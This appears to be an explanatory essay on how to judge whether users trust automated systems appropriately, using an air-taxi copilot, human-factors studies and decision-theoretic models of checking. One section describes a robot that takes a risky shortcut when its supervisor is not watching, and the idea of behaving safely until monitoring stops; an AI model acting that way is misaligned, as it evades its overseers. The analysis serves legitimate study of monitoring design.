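# Judging whether users trust an automated system appropriately when their checking is unseen or misreported

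## The problem: a confirmation does not show that a check was made

Automated systems now do much of the measuring and calculating in aircraft, power plants and cars, but they often rely on a person to confirm the results. The system displays a reading or recommendation, and the person presses a button to accept or reject it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have asked for decades whether people trust such systems too much, too little or about as much as they should. Knowing what a particular user did before pressing the button would help answer that question for that user, but the system usually records only the button press.

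An air taxi design illustrates the problem. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for short passenger flights over a city, which the team built and ran in a flight simulator. The aircraft has three sources for its own position: GPS, lidar (which measures distances with a laser) and an inertial unit (which tracks the aircraft's own movements). GPS becomes unreliable among tall buildings. The software counts a sensor as reliable if its position is within a set horizontal and vertical distance of at least one of the other two, and the permitted distance depends on height above the ground. When GPS fails that test, the software warns the pilot, displays a position calculated from lidar and the inertial unit, and waits for the pilot, who is in command and makes the final decision, to answer "agree"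 or "disagree". If the pilot agrees and another reliable sensor is available, the aircraft switches to it. If the pilot disagrees, nothing changes.

The researchers then set out to prove the arrangement safe. They wrote a formal model, a description exact enough for a program to check by logic, in which the software and the pilot are both components with a contract. Under the pilot's contract, the pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" one time step after the software flags a sensor, and gives neither answer at any other time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can place requirements on a person as they can on a circuit, so the contract represents the behaviour they expect. They also point out that the proof is conditional. The team has the safety properties if the software and the pilot both meet their requirements. They left the case of a pilot who answers late or never to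 future work.

The project returned to that pilot. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Davis) lists a delayed response among the faults that the team later analysed. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) modelled a pilot who gives no response, and their checking tool produced a two-step counterexample. In it, the software flags the sensor in use and a reliable alternative is available, but the pilot does not respond, so the aircraft keeps navigating by the bad sensor. In the scenario they then simulated, the software can switch sensors itself if the pilot has not answered within five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold.

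So silence counts as a fault, but agreeing without checking does not. A pilot who presses "agree" at every warning, without once looking at the map or out of the window, fully meets the 2021 contract. The proof would not catch the consequences either. Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine properties of the team, such as "if the operator disagrees, the active sensor should not change". Where these properties mention reliability, they mean the software's own assessment of the sensor, and none refers to the aircraft's actual position. All nine would therefore still hold if the software wrongly judged a working GPS to be unreliable and the pilot agreed without checking.

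### What can lie behind an "agree"

Suppose the software has flagged GPS and the pilot has pressed "agree". At least four different stories fit.

1. A sound check. The pilot compares the GPS position with a bridge below, sees that GPS is off by a block, and agrees.
2. A check that misses the error. GPS is in fact right, and lidar and the inertial unit are both wrong in the same direction. The pilot looks for the bridge, mistakes another one for it, and agrees.
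3. No check. The pilot is talking to the control tower and presses "agree" to clear the warning.
4. A false statement. The company's procedures require a comparison with a landmark. The pilot has not made one, and presses "agree" knowing that the company will read it as a report that the comparison took place.

The software receives the same signal each time. (Had the pilot in the second story found the right bridge, the answer would have been "disagree", which is the one answer that carries some news.)

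The pilot may also have made a good check that left no trace. Someone who has watched the river go past for the last minute already knows roughly where the aircraft is, and can answer a GPS warning in half a second without touching the display. A system that timed the answer or counted taps on the map would classify this pilot as careless. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence of a missing check unless the system monitors every place where the user could have looked.

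The distinction between an empty answer and a false one is also less clear than it looks in the list. A pilot who answers "set" on an airline checklist is making a claim about the position of the flaps. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes pilots who say "set" without looking at either the flap handle or the gauge, and who would be upset to hear that they had done so. It also cites NASA studies that tracked pilots' eyes in flight and found that pilots don't always look, and that sometimes they look but see what they expect instead of what is there. These pilots aren't lying, but their answers are still misreports because they don't match what happened, and pilots asked about it afterwards would only make the same mistake again.

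Some outputs cannot be checked at all. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) examines what can go wrong when an autonomous system recommends a new landing sequence to an operator. One possibility is that the operator cannot understand the recommendation. The operator may then reject it and use their own plan, or accept it anyway. An operator who accepts it may have read every line carefully but had nothing to compare it with.

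The right remedy depends on which story is true. Better landmarks on the map would help the pilot who mistook the bridge, but not the one who never looked. Fewer warnings might help the pilot who was busy with the tower. The dishonest pilot could tick a box that says "I have cross-checked the position" without having done so. The pilot who had been watching the river needed no remedy.

### Trust, reliance and checking

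In everyday speech, all of these pilots "trust" the software, but judging them requires a narrower definition. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the same definition for teams of people and AI systems. Because trust in this sense is an attitude, a log cannot record it.

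Reliance is acting on the system's output. Unlike trust, it is behaviour, which others can observe. Lee and See place trust at the start of a chain: attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect that last step. A busy pilot may let the software choose the sensor while thinking poorly of it, and another may trust it completely but have no time to switch it on. The National Academies note that many studies nonetheless measure trust simply as reliance or compliance. Measured that way, a long run of "agree" counts as trust, but under Lee and See's definition it is reliance, and the reasons for it are unknown.

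Verification, or checking, means comparing the output with information that could show it to be wrong. It is separate from reliance because a person can do both, as the pilot does in the sound check above. What counts as a check depends on the error in question. The air taxi's display has markers showing where each of the three sensors puts the aircraft. Looking at them could reveal that the software had named the wrong sensor as the odd one out. But if lidar and the inertial unit shared an error, their markers would still appear together, and the pilot would need the bridge to detect the error.

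Complacency is checking less than is appropriate. How much a user ought to check depends on how reliable the system is, what is at stake, and how much time and effort a check takes, so a pilot who skips a slow check on a trivial warning from an excellent system is not complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency therefore seems to depend more on where people direct their attention than on their character.

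A commission error is following a wrong recommendation from an automated system. It is an event that happens only when the system is wrong, whereas complacency is a way of working that can go on for years without harm as long as the system happens to be right. In *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA, Skitka counts both following the system without checking and following it despite contrary information as commission errors. Skitka distinguishes these from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system failed to announce it. An omission error involves no confirmation, since nobody asked for one.

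One of Skitka's experiments shows that people can rely too much on an aid even when they underestimate its accuracy. Students flew a simple simulated flight with a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told them that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Six times the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. On average the students followed 3.92 of the six, and 23.1% of them followed all six. Afterwards they estimated the accuracy of the aid's directives at about 82%, when it was 94%. Someone who knew only these estimates would have judged the students slightly too sceptical of the aid.

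Even here, where the right answer was known in advance, the button presses do not show whether a student who followed a wrong directive never looked at the gauge or read it and believed the aid instead. Partly to distinguish between these two explanations, Skitka ran three more studies using paper scenarios that presented both kinds of information side by side.

### The second check in a team

A pilot is asked to confirm the software's judgment because two judgments should catch more errors than one. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took this arrangement from crew resource management, the training in communication and decision-making that airlines give to two-pilot crews. Crews trained this way wait for an acknowledgement to be sure that the other crew member knows what they have just heard. The software copilot also waits for an acknowledgement, but it has to infer from it that the pilot knows.

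The design relies heavily on that inference. When the researchers compared the working software with its requirements, they found that it did not perform a required check on whether the sensor it was about to recommend was reliable. They found this fault on the ground, through formal verification. In flight, the pilot's answer would have been the last barrier to a switch from one bad sensor to another. In a real case of bad position data that Lee and See recall, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

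A second judgment is useful only if it can differ from the first. The National Academies quote a similar argument by Chiou and Lee, that adjusting a person's trust to a machine's abilities makes no difference when the two tend to do well and badly on the same cases. The pilot who checks GPS against the software's own corrected position is close to that situation, and the pilot who always presses "agree" is the extreme case. The log then records two judgments about the GPS when the team has made only one. The strength of an "agree" as evidence depends on how often the pilot checks and how often a check catches an error, and the log records neither.

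Empty confirmations can also accumulate. In the second air-taxi scenario, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot calls off the landing. The software brings up a checklist, reminds the pilot that GPS is unreliable, and offers a new landing site with a route. The pilot acknowledges the corrected position and then accepts the site or asks for alternatives. The record now contains two acknowledgements of the same position, but quite possibly nobody has looked out of the window to check it.

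In Skitka's study of 144 students working alone or in pairs, neither telling people to verify the aid's directives nor adding a second crew member reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive. Some students were trained that they must verify every directive, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each one. The average was 3.25 commission errors out of six. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how people come to make them did help, but that group still made 2.59 commission errors on average, against 3.84 under the ordinary instructions. These were students on a simplified task, and the copilots also had multiplication problems to do, but Skitka reports that a related simulator study with two-pilot crews found the same problem.

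Working airline crews depart from their procedures too. Berman and Dismukes (2010) observed 60 flights by three airlines from two countries to find out how checklists and monitoring work in practice. NASA's presentation *Flight Path Monitoring Good Bad Ugly* reports that they found 1 to 19 deviations from checklist and monitoring procedures per flight. Deviations can take many forms other than confirming an item without looking at it, so the figure does not measure how often crews did that. It still means that the written procedure is a poor guide to what a crew did on a given flight.

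Confirmations given without checking can also mislead a system that learns from its users. Ganeriwala and colleagues extended the air-taxi software so that it adapts to the pilot's preferences about warnings for moderate sensor errors. An "agree" counts as a reward and makes the same warning more likely next time, and a "disagree" counts as a penalty. They trained it on a scripted pilot with fixed preferences, so every "agree" was guaranteed to reflect a preference. But a live pilot who presses "agree" to get rid of warnings would train the software to issue more of them. Those extra warnings would compete for the pilot's attention, and the 2010 review reports that people stop checking under that condition.

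## Theory: how much checking is appropriate

To judge whether a pilot was complacent, we need to know how much checking was appropriate. Suppose the air taxi's pilot presses "agree" without looking at the map or out of the window, and the software's warning about GPS happens to be right. The pilot gave the correct answer, but would have given the same answer if the software had been wrong. This pilot meets some of the standards researchers have proposed for judging users and fails others.

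### Trust that matches the system

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) collected the definitions used in 65 articles, selected from 1,697 dating from 2012 to mid-2022. The most common term was "calibrated trust", followed by "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust". Researchers often use such terms interchangeably, but the definitions differ in substance. Some compare a person's trust with the system's reliability. Others count how often the person followed the system when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. One definition, written for teams of people and robots, requires people to give the robot the jobs it does better or more safely and keep the rest.

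Mehrotra and colleagues define trust as appropriate when a system is exactly as trustworthy as the person believes it to be. They accept that such trust can rest on poor grounds. In their example, a shopper trusts a website because it looks polished. If the site happens to be reliable, the shopper's trust is appropriate but not "warranted", because the site's reliability did not cause it.

Lee and See developed the best-known version of this idea and distinguish several ways trust can fail to match a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. A person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds its capabilities and distrusts it when their trust falls short. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A pilot's trust has poor resolution if it is much the same for a copilot that errs once in ten warnings as for one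 that errs once in a thousand. Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a pilot might trust the software's sensor warnings but not its choice of landing sites. With high temporal specificity, the pilot's trust would fall when the aircraft flew among tall buildings and recover over open ground.

Calibration alone doesn't settle whether the pilot should have looked out of the window, because it doesn't account for how serious an error would be or how long a check takes. If the pilot believed that the software's warnings were right 99 times in 100, and they were, the pilot was perfectly calibrated. But one error in 100 might be tolerable in a parking sensor and intolerable in an aircraft. A person's general readiness to trust automation is also a poor guide to how much they check. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which,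 when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%.

### Being right, and deciding well

To avoid the problem of measuring attitudes, many researchers count how often users rely on the system appropriately, meaning that they accept its output when it is correct and reject it when it is not. One paper that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed computes appropriate trust as the share of tasks on which participants did this, and notes that this share is effectively the accuracy of their final decisions.

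The pilot who agreed without looking passes this test, but would have failed it if the software had been wrong, despite pressing the same button for the same reason. The test measures the outcome, which for a single confirmation depends mostly on whether the software was right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the case-by-case standard also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too rarely. But when researchers apply the case-by-case standard to the same experiments, they attribute most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which the standard classifies as following the AI too often. The standard also gives every mistake equal weight, so following a wrong AI counts the same whether the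 person's own judgment was about as likely to be right as the AI's or far more likely.

Guo and colleagues compare people instead with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and no more. They treat the person's own initial judgment and the AI's recommendation as two pieces of advice, and the decision-maker chooses which to follow. The reliance level, γ, is the probability of choosing the AI's advice when the two differ:

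γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of the rational decision-maker, who picks whichever advice has the better expected result given everything visible in that case. A person with a higher γ over-relies on the AI, and one with a lower γ under-relies on it.

Following the AI the right number of times is not enough, because a person can follow it in the wrong cases. The framework therefore divides the shortfall in performance into two parts. Let R be the rational decision-maker's expected score, B the real user's score, and Rm the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real user does. Let Δ be the amount by which R exceeds the score from always following the better of the two advisers. Then:

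- reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom
- discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ, the cost of following it in the wrong cases

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A pilot's estimate of position disagrees with the software's 100 times, and each time exactly one of them is right. In 80 cases the aircraft is over open ground, where the software is right 90% of the time. In the other 20 it is among towers, where the software is right 30% of the time. The rational decision-maker follows the software over open ground and the pilot's estimate among towers, and is right 86 times on average. Always following the software would be right 78 times on average, so Δ is 8.

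The appropriate level of reliance is 80%, so a pilot who always follows the software over-relies on it and loses 8 correct answers. Another pilot follows it exactly 80% of the time but pays no attention to where the aircraft is. Although this reliance level is appropriate, the pilot is right only 66.8 times on average, a loss of 19.2, and would do better by always following the software.

Guo and colleagues found something similar in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had made people over-rely on it. People did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment,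 by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. On average, the participants did worse than they would have by accepting every AI answer.

The rational decision-maker's score is hard to estimate, however, because every hotel review is different and there is no record of how often the AI is right about reviews exactly like a given one. The main estimates treat each case as its own category, so the imaginary decision-maker in effect knows the correct answer, which brings back some hindsight. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the analysis with similar cases grouped together, and they report that their conclusions held.

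The framework does not cover the pilot who agreed without looking. Guo and colleagues assume that the person has already made a prediction before considering the AI's advice, and they define reliance only where the prediction and the advice differ. This pilot has made no prediction. Someone confirming a sensor reading can make one only by doing the check, so a standard for such users has to account for the time that checking takes.

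### When a check pays for itself

Let f be the probability that an output is wrong, d the probability that a check reveals an existing error, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c the cost of one check. A user who accepts an output without checking loses f × L on average. A user who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check misses an error, so the average cost is c + f × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

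f × d × L > c

This assumes that a detected error causes no further loss and that checking never leads the user to reject a correct output. If correcting a detected error causes a loss r, L − r replaces L.

Suppose a check costs $2, an accepted error costs $500, and a check catches 90% of errors. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50 on average, which is more than it costs, so the user should check. If 0.2% are wrong, a check saves only $0.90, so the user should not check. The break-even error rate is about 0.44%, or one wrong output in 225.

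With these numbers, the pilot who agreed without looking acted appropriately if the software errs once in 500 warnings, but not if it errs once in 100. This is true even though the software was right this time, because whether a pilot is at fault for skipping a check depends on whether the check was worthwhile, however the flight turns out.

Under this rule, if outputs look the same to the user, either all of them are worth checking or none are. In practice, outputs seldom look the same. Suppose the software makes 20 errors in 10,000 warnings, an overall rate of 0.2%, but 11 of the errors fall among the 1,000 warnings it gives between tall buildings. The error rate is 1.1% there and 0.1% elsewhere. Never checking leads to a loss of 10,000 from accepted errors. Checking everything raises the loss to 21,000, nearly all of it from the checks themselves. Checking only between tall buildings reduces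 it to 7,050. The pilot should therefore check only the warnings given between tall buildings, which requires trust specific enough to distinguish between the two settings.

Good calibration matters less than checking when it is worthwhile. A user who believes that 3% of outputs are wrong when the true figure is 1% trusts the system too little, but still checks when a well-informed user would. A user who believes the figure is 0.5% when it is 0.4% is almost perfectly calibrated, but checks when it isn't worthwhile. Each of those unnecessary checks wastes only 0.2, however.

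At an error rate of 1%, a check that costs 2 has to catch at least 40% of errors to be worth making. Comparing GPS with the software's own corrected position would catch far fewer, and telling the pilot to compare them more carefully would increase c without increasing d much.

### When the user does not bear the loss

So far, the same person has borne both the burden of checking and the full loss from errors. This is roughly true of a pilot on board an aircraft, but not of a clerk who confirms an AI's summary of a customer's claim. If the user bears all of c but only a share s of the loss, checking is worthwhile for the user only when s × f × d × L > c.

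At an error rate of 1%, that requires the user to bear at least 44% of the loss. An employee who would bear a tenth of it gains 0.45 from a check that costs 2. Skipping the check saves the employee 2, but everyone affected together loses 4.5 on average. The employee may already know exactly how often the system fails, in which case more information about its reliability would not change the decision. Participants in experiments may also have too little at stake to check. Skitka's students underestimated the aid's accuracy, but they may still have followed so many wrong directives because a mistake in a simulated flight had very little consequence for them.

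The opposite problem arises when a company bears the loss from errors but not the cost of checking. It has reason to demand a check of every output, even when the error rate is 0.2% and each check costs the user 2 but saves the company an average of 0.9. A user who skips those checks breaks the procedure but doesn't check too little by the standard of total cost. A report that the user made them is still false. So someone who finds that a pilot broke a checking procedure still has to ask whether the procedure was sensible.

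A company could make users bear more of the loss by penalising skipped checks, but only if it can detect them.

### Missed faults and complacency

Accident investigators and experimenters often conclude that someone who missed a fault was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this inference in 2000, and Moray returned to the argument in 2003. An operator with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will be looking elsewhere when some faults occur. A missed fault therefore doesn't show that the operator looked too rarely. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's further complaint that the word "complacency" blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

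In the air-taxi example, judging pilots by the errors they miss can be misleading. The pilot who checks only between tall buildings misses about 10 of the 20 errors, yet has the lowest total cost of the three policies. The pilot who checks everything misses only two, at three times the total cost. An investigator who knew only how many errors the first pilot missed would probably recommend retraining.

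To show complacency, an investigator needs a normative sampling rate, which is how often an ideal observer would have looked in the same circumstances. Complacency means looking less often than that, and looking more often wastes effort. Accident statistics rarely include such a rate. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined, going back to 2005. No automation was involved, but the same difficulty applies, because the figure covers only cases where something went wrong and nobody counted how often the same behaviour had ended safely.

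One of those incidents also shows how people come to underestimate f. In 2015 a team near Doncaster had walked back from its work site without having the trains stopped. Nothing happened, so after lunch the team assumed it could do the same again, and nearly had an accident. A short run of good results is poor evidence about rare events. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 61% chance that its first 50 outputs will all be correct. If it is wrong 0.2% of the time, the chance is 90%. A user who has seen 50 correct outputs can hardly tell which of these systems they are using, but by the simple rule they should check the one with the 1% error rate and not the other.

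Gemma Innes-Jones, whose 2012 conference paper the Aerossurance article discusses, would replace "complacency" with two concepts, risk perception and risk tolerance. These roughly separate people who misjudge f from people who judge it correctly and accept the loss. The distinction is useful because the first group needs better information and the second may not, but investigators still need a norm to decide how much risk is too much.

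Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply such a norm in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation in which a person performs several tasks at once, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, which let them calculate the best one and compare participants with it. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

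This result can be reconciled with the simple rule, under which reliability can determine whether a user should check at all, because the two concern different decisions. The rule applies to a separate decision about each output, and it lets the user accept an error that isn't worth the effort of catching. Someone sampling an instrument has to decide how long to look away from it. If a fault stays visible for ten seconds and the operator must not miss any, the operator has to look at least once every ten seconds, whether faults occur hourly or yearly. A requirement like this would explain why the result doesn't depend on reliability. Reliability would matter again if the operator could let some faults pass in order to do other work, because the expected loss from looking away would then depend on how often faults occur.

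Someone who watches a very reliable system may be right to stop checking under the simple rule, but under a fixed sampling requirement they should keep checking as often as before. The fixed requirement is the more natural choice when missing a fault would be disastrous and a glance takes almost no effort.

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from earlier experiments. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a more "expensive" way, meaning that the model assigned a higher cost to how they divided their attention. Experimenters had attributed such participants' poor monitoring to complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have got worse if the reliable automation was making them careless. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the later review of the experiments, nevertheless concludes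 that practice alone does not overcome complacency. Both findings could be true, because people can improve without reaching the optimum. How close these participants came to it depends on the costs that the model assigns to each kind of glance.

Checking also keeps the user's estimate of f up to date, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. A pilot who has stopped checking because only 0.2% of warnings are wrong will not notice if a software update raises the figure to 1%. So even a user of an excellent system has some reason to check occasionally, although each check is not worth the effort for that output alone.

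### When being watched changes behaviour

All of these calculations assume that checking does not change the system's error rate. This is reasonable for a GPS receiver, whose accuracy does not depend on whether the pilot checks it, but less so for a system that pursues its own objectives and can take shortcuts when nobody is watching. Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati (2019) analysed that situation in *To Monitor Or Not* as a game between a robot and a human supervisor.

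The robot has to bring an employee a coffee and a parcel. It can make two trips, which every possible supervisor would consider safe, or carry both on one tray, which takes less effort but might spill coffee on the parcel. The robot doesn't know whether its supervisor objects to the single tray. The supervisor can inspect the robot's plan, watch the robot carry it out, or do neither, and will stop the robot if they see something unsafe. The robot is not malicious, in that it never shows one plan and carries out another, but it prefers the single tray if it can use it without being stopped.

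Sengupta and colleagues took the robot's costs from planning software and chose the penalty sizes. The payoffs below are for a supervisor who does object to the single tray, with the robot's payoff listed first.

| | Supervisor inspects the plan | Supervisor watches the robot | Supervisor does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uses one tray | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.5 | −13.54, −20 |
| Robot makes two trips | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |

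If the supervisor always inspects the plan, the robot makes two trips. But a supervisor who knows that the robot will make two trips would save 0.95 by not inspecting. Without inspection, the robot switches to one tray, which gives the supervisor good reason to inspect again. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change on its own) in which each side always makes the same choice.

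The usual remedy is an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random with certain probabilities. Sengupta and colleagues reject it because the robot would then sometimes take the risky option. They look instead for a rate of monitoring that makes the safe plan the robot's better choice every time. If q_N is the probability that the supervisor does neither kind of monitoring and q_E the probability of watching the robot at work, the robot prefers two trips whenever

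10q_N − 3q_E − 5.74 < 0

They call the edge of this region the trust boundary. If a supervisor only inspects plans, q_E is zero and q_N must stay below 0.574, so inspecting slightly more than 43% of plans at random is enough to keep the robot safe all the time. That costs the supervisor about 0.41 per job, compared with 0.95 for inspecting every plan. Watching the robot at work about a third of the time would also be enough, because it is a stronger deterrent, but it would cost about 2.6 per job.

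Under the simple rule, checking only some of the outputs that look alike is never best, because the rule treats f as fixed. In the game, f depends on v, the probability of a check. The robot always takes the shortcut when v is below the boundary and never takes it when v is above. Once v is above the boundary, extra checks therefore have no shortcuts to find or deter.

A skipped check also means something different here. If a supervisor skips an inspection and the robot makes two trips anyway, that is not merely luck, because the robot made them in case the supervisor looked. But this justifies skipping the check only if the supervisor inspects often and unpredictably enough overall, which no single skipped inspection can show.

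The policy is harder to maintain than the calculation implies. The robot has to know how often the supervisor inspects without knowing which plans will be inspected. The supervisor has to keep putting effort into inspections that always find a safe plan, and is always tempted to stop. Sengupta and colleagues analysed a single round. They leave for later work the possibility that, over repeated rounds, a robot might behave safely at first so that its supervisor stops looking.

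Economists have studied a similar problem between people. Ichino and Muehlheusser (2003), in *How often should you open the door*, show that monitoring a partner closely early in a relationship may not be optimal. A partner who is constantly watched cannot show how they behave when unobserved, which the other partner needs to know before relying on them.

Sengupta and colleagues also tested whether people find a good rate of monitoring on their own. They asked 32 engineering graduate students to divide an hour between monitoring the robot and grading exam papers for in-game money. The best monitoring time was 19.62 minutes. In the first of five trials, only five students came close. Another 18 monitored for longer than necessary, and nine spent so long grading that the robot took the risky plan and they lost money. By the last two trials, most students had moved towards the optimum. But 15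 students with high average scores kept changing their strategies, and sometimes monitored so little that the robot took the risky plan.

The students had advantages that few real users have. They could see the payoffs for every combination of choices, and after each trial they learned what the robot had done and how that had affected their payoff. A pilot who confirms a sensor warning without looking usually can't tell from a safe landing whether the warning was right.

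## Theory: what a confirmation can tell the system

An airline that wants to know whether its pilots check enough usually has one source of evidence it can easily collect, the record of their answers. What it can learn from that record depends on the error rate f, the probability v that a pilot checks an output, and the probability d that a check reveals an existing error.

### Counting rejections

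Two assumptions make the problem easy to start on, although neither is quite true: users who do not check always confirm, and nobody rejects a correct output. A rejection then happens only when the output is wrong, the user checks it, and the check reveals the error. If users are equally likely to check right and wrong outputs,

rejection rate = f × v × d

Suppose users reject 135 outputs in 10,000, a rate of 1.35%. Very different situations produce that figure:

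| Outputs that are wrong (f) | Outputs the user checks (v) | Errors a check reveals (d) | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Errors accepted per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 90% | 135 | 365 |
| 5% | 90% | 30% | 135 | 365 |
| 1.5% | 100% | 90% | 135 | 15 |

A user who checks few outputs but checks them well leaves the same record as one who checks nearly all of them badly. Both accept about 24 times as many errors as the user who checks every output of the better system. At the earlier costs of $2 per check and $500 per accepted error, checking is worthwhile in all three situations. The user who checks 30% of outputs is therefore checking too little and the user who checks all of them is not, but the airline cannot tell from the answers which of them it employs.

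Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of the product of f, v and d, but it doesn't separate the three. Since v and d cannot exceed 1, the airline can conclude that at least 1.35% of outputs are wrong, but not how much higher the figure might be. A record with no rejections is consistent with either a flawless system or a user who has never looked. Trends are also ambiguous. If the rejection rate falls from 1.35% to 0.9%, the software may be making a third fewer errors or the users may be checking a third less often.

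Estimating the three numbers separately requires information beyond the users' answers. With planted faults, f doesn't affect the rejection rate, because every planted output is wrong by design and the share that users reject is v × d. A record of what users opened or looked at can help estimate v.

Experts can also supply the right answers afterwards. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, used expert answers to assess one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray diagnoses, counting a case as correct if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician was right 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with an AI's output, and the AI alone was right 36.8% of the time. Their model assumes that someone who detects an AI error redoes the case with their usual success rate, and from this they calculate that the clinician detected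 9.3% of the AI's errors. That figure is an estimate of v × d, so it could describe someone who seldom checked or someone whose checks seldom caught errors. It also depends on a difference of one case, since the AI was right in 14 cases alone and the clinician was right in 15 with its output. A clinician who corrected three of the AI's errors but spoiled two of its right answers would produce the same difference. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way of fitting their model to data, not as a test of it.

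Recording a reviewer's checks makes it easier to tell why it missed errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one language model reviewed financial briefs that another had drafted. Its only tool displayed one line of a company's statement at a time, and the server counted each use. The reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure 20 times, and it corrected the figure every time. Its misses therefore came from lines it had not looked up, and the remedy was to make it look up more of them. Twenty successes in a row would still be fairly likely if d were 0.95. The result is not direct evidence about people, who can look at an error and miss it. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed the steps of an AI agent missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made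 them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Asking users to rate their confidence in each confirmation would therefore be a poor way to estimate d.

### What one confirmation is worth

Before anyone answers, the probability that an output is wrong is f. Once the user has confirmed it, Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives

Pr(wrong | confirmed) = f × (1 − v × d) / (1 − f × v × d)

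The numerator is the share of outputs that are wrong but that the user confirms, and the denominator is the share of all outputs that the user confirms. With f at 5% and d at 0.9, the probability of error after a confirmation is about 0.5% if the user always checks, 3.7% if the user checks 30% of the time, and 5% if the user never checks, which is the same as before the confirmation.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Each confirmation multiplies the odds that the output is wrong by 1 − v × d. For the user who checks 30% of the time, that factor is 0.73, so a confirmation lowers the odds of error by about a quarter. An engineer who assumed the user had checked would multiply by 0.1 instead and underestimate the remaining odds of error sevenfold.

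Asking the same person again helps less than the formula implies. Two independent confirmations with a factor of 0.73 each would reduce the probability of error from 5% to 2.7%. But suppose the 30% is an average because 30% of users check everything and the rest check nothing. If a user of unknown type confirms the same output twice, the probability falls only to 3.6%, because anyone who skipped the first check also skips the second. The air taxi pilot's two acknowledgements of the same corrected position may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

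### When the assumptions fail

Users sometimes reject correct outputs. Let g be the probability that a user who checks a correct output rejects it. The rejection rate becomes v × [f × d + (1 − f) × g], and it no longer gives even a minimum value for f. Suppose a user checks everything, catches 90% of errors, and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. A system that is wrong only about 0.4% of the time would then produce the same 1.35% rejection rate, and nearly three quarters of the rejections would be mistakes. Some people may also press "disagree" without looking, out of habit or dislike of the system, and their rejections are no more informative than an empty confirmation.

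An airline could investigate every rejection to find out which were justified. That would recover f × v × d, but it would not show how many of the confirmed outputs were wrong.

People also do not choose at random what to check. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that 400 of these errors are among 1,000 outputs that look suspicious. A user who checks only the suspicious outputs, with d at 0.9, rejects 360. An analyst who knew f and d but assumed random checking would conclude that v was 80%, although the user checked only 10% of the outputs. The 80% is still the chance that this user checks an output that is wrong, which is the chance that matters for safety. But an output confirmed after a real check can be more likely to be wrong than one confirmed without a check. Here, 6.3% of the suspicious outputs that the user checked and confirmed are wrong, compared with 1.1% of the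 ordinary outputs that the user confirmed without checking.

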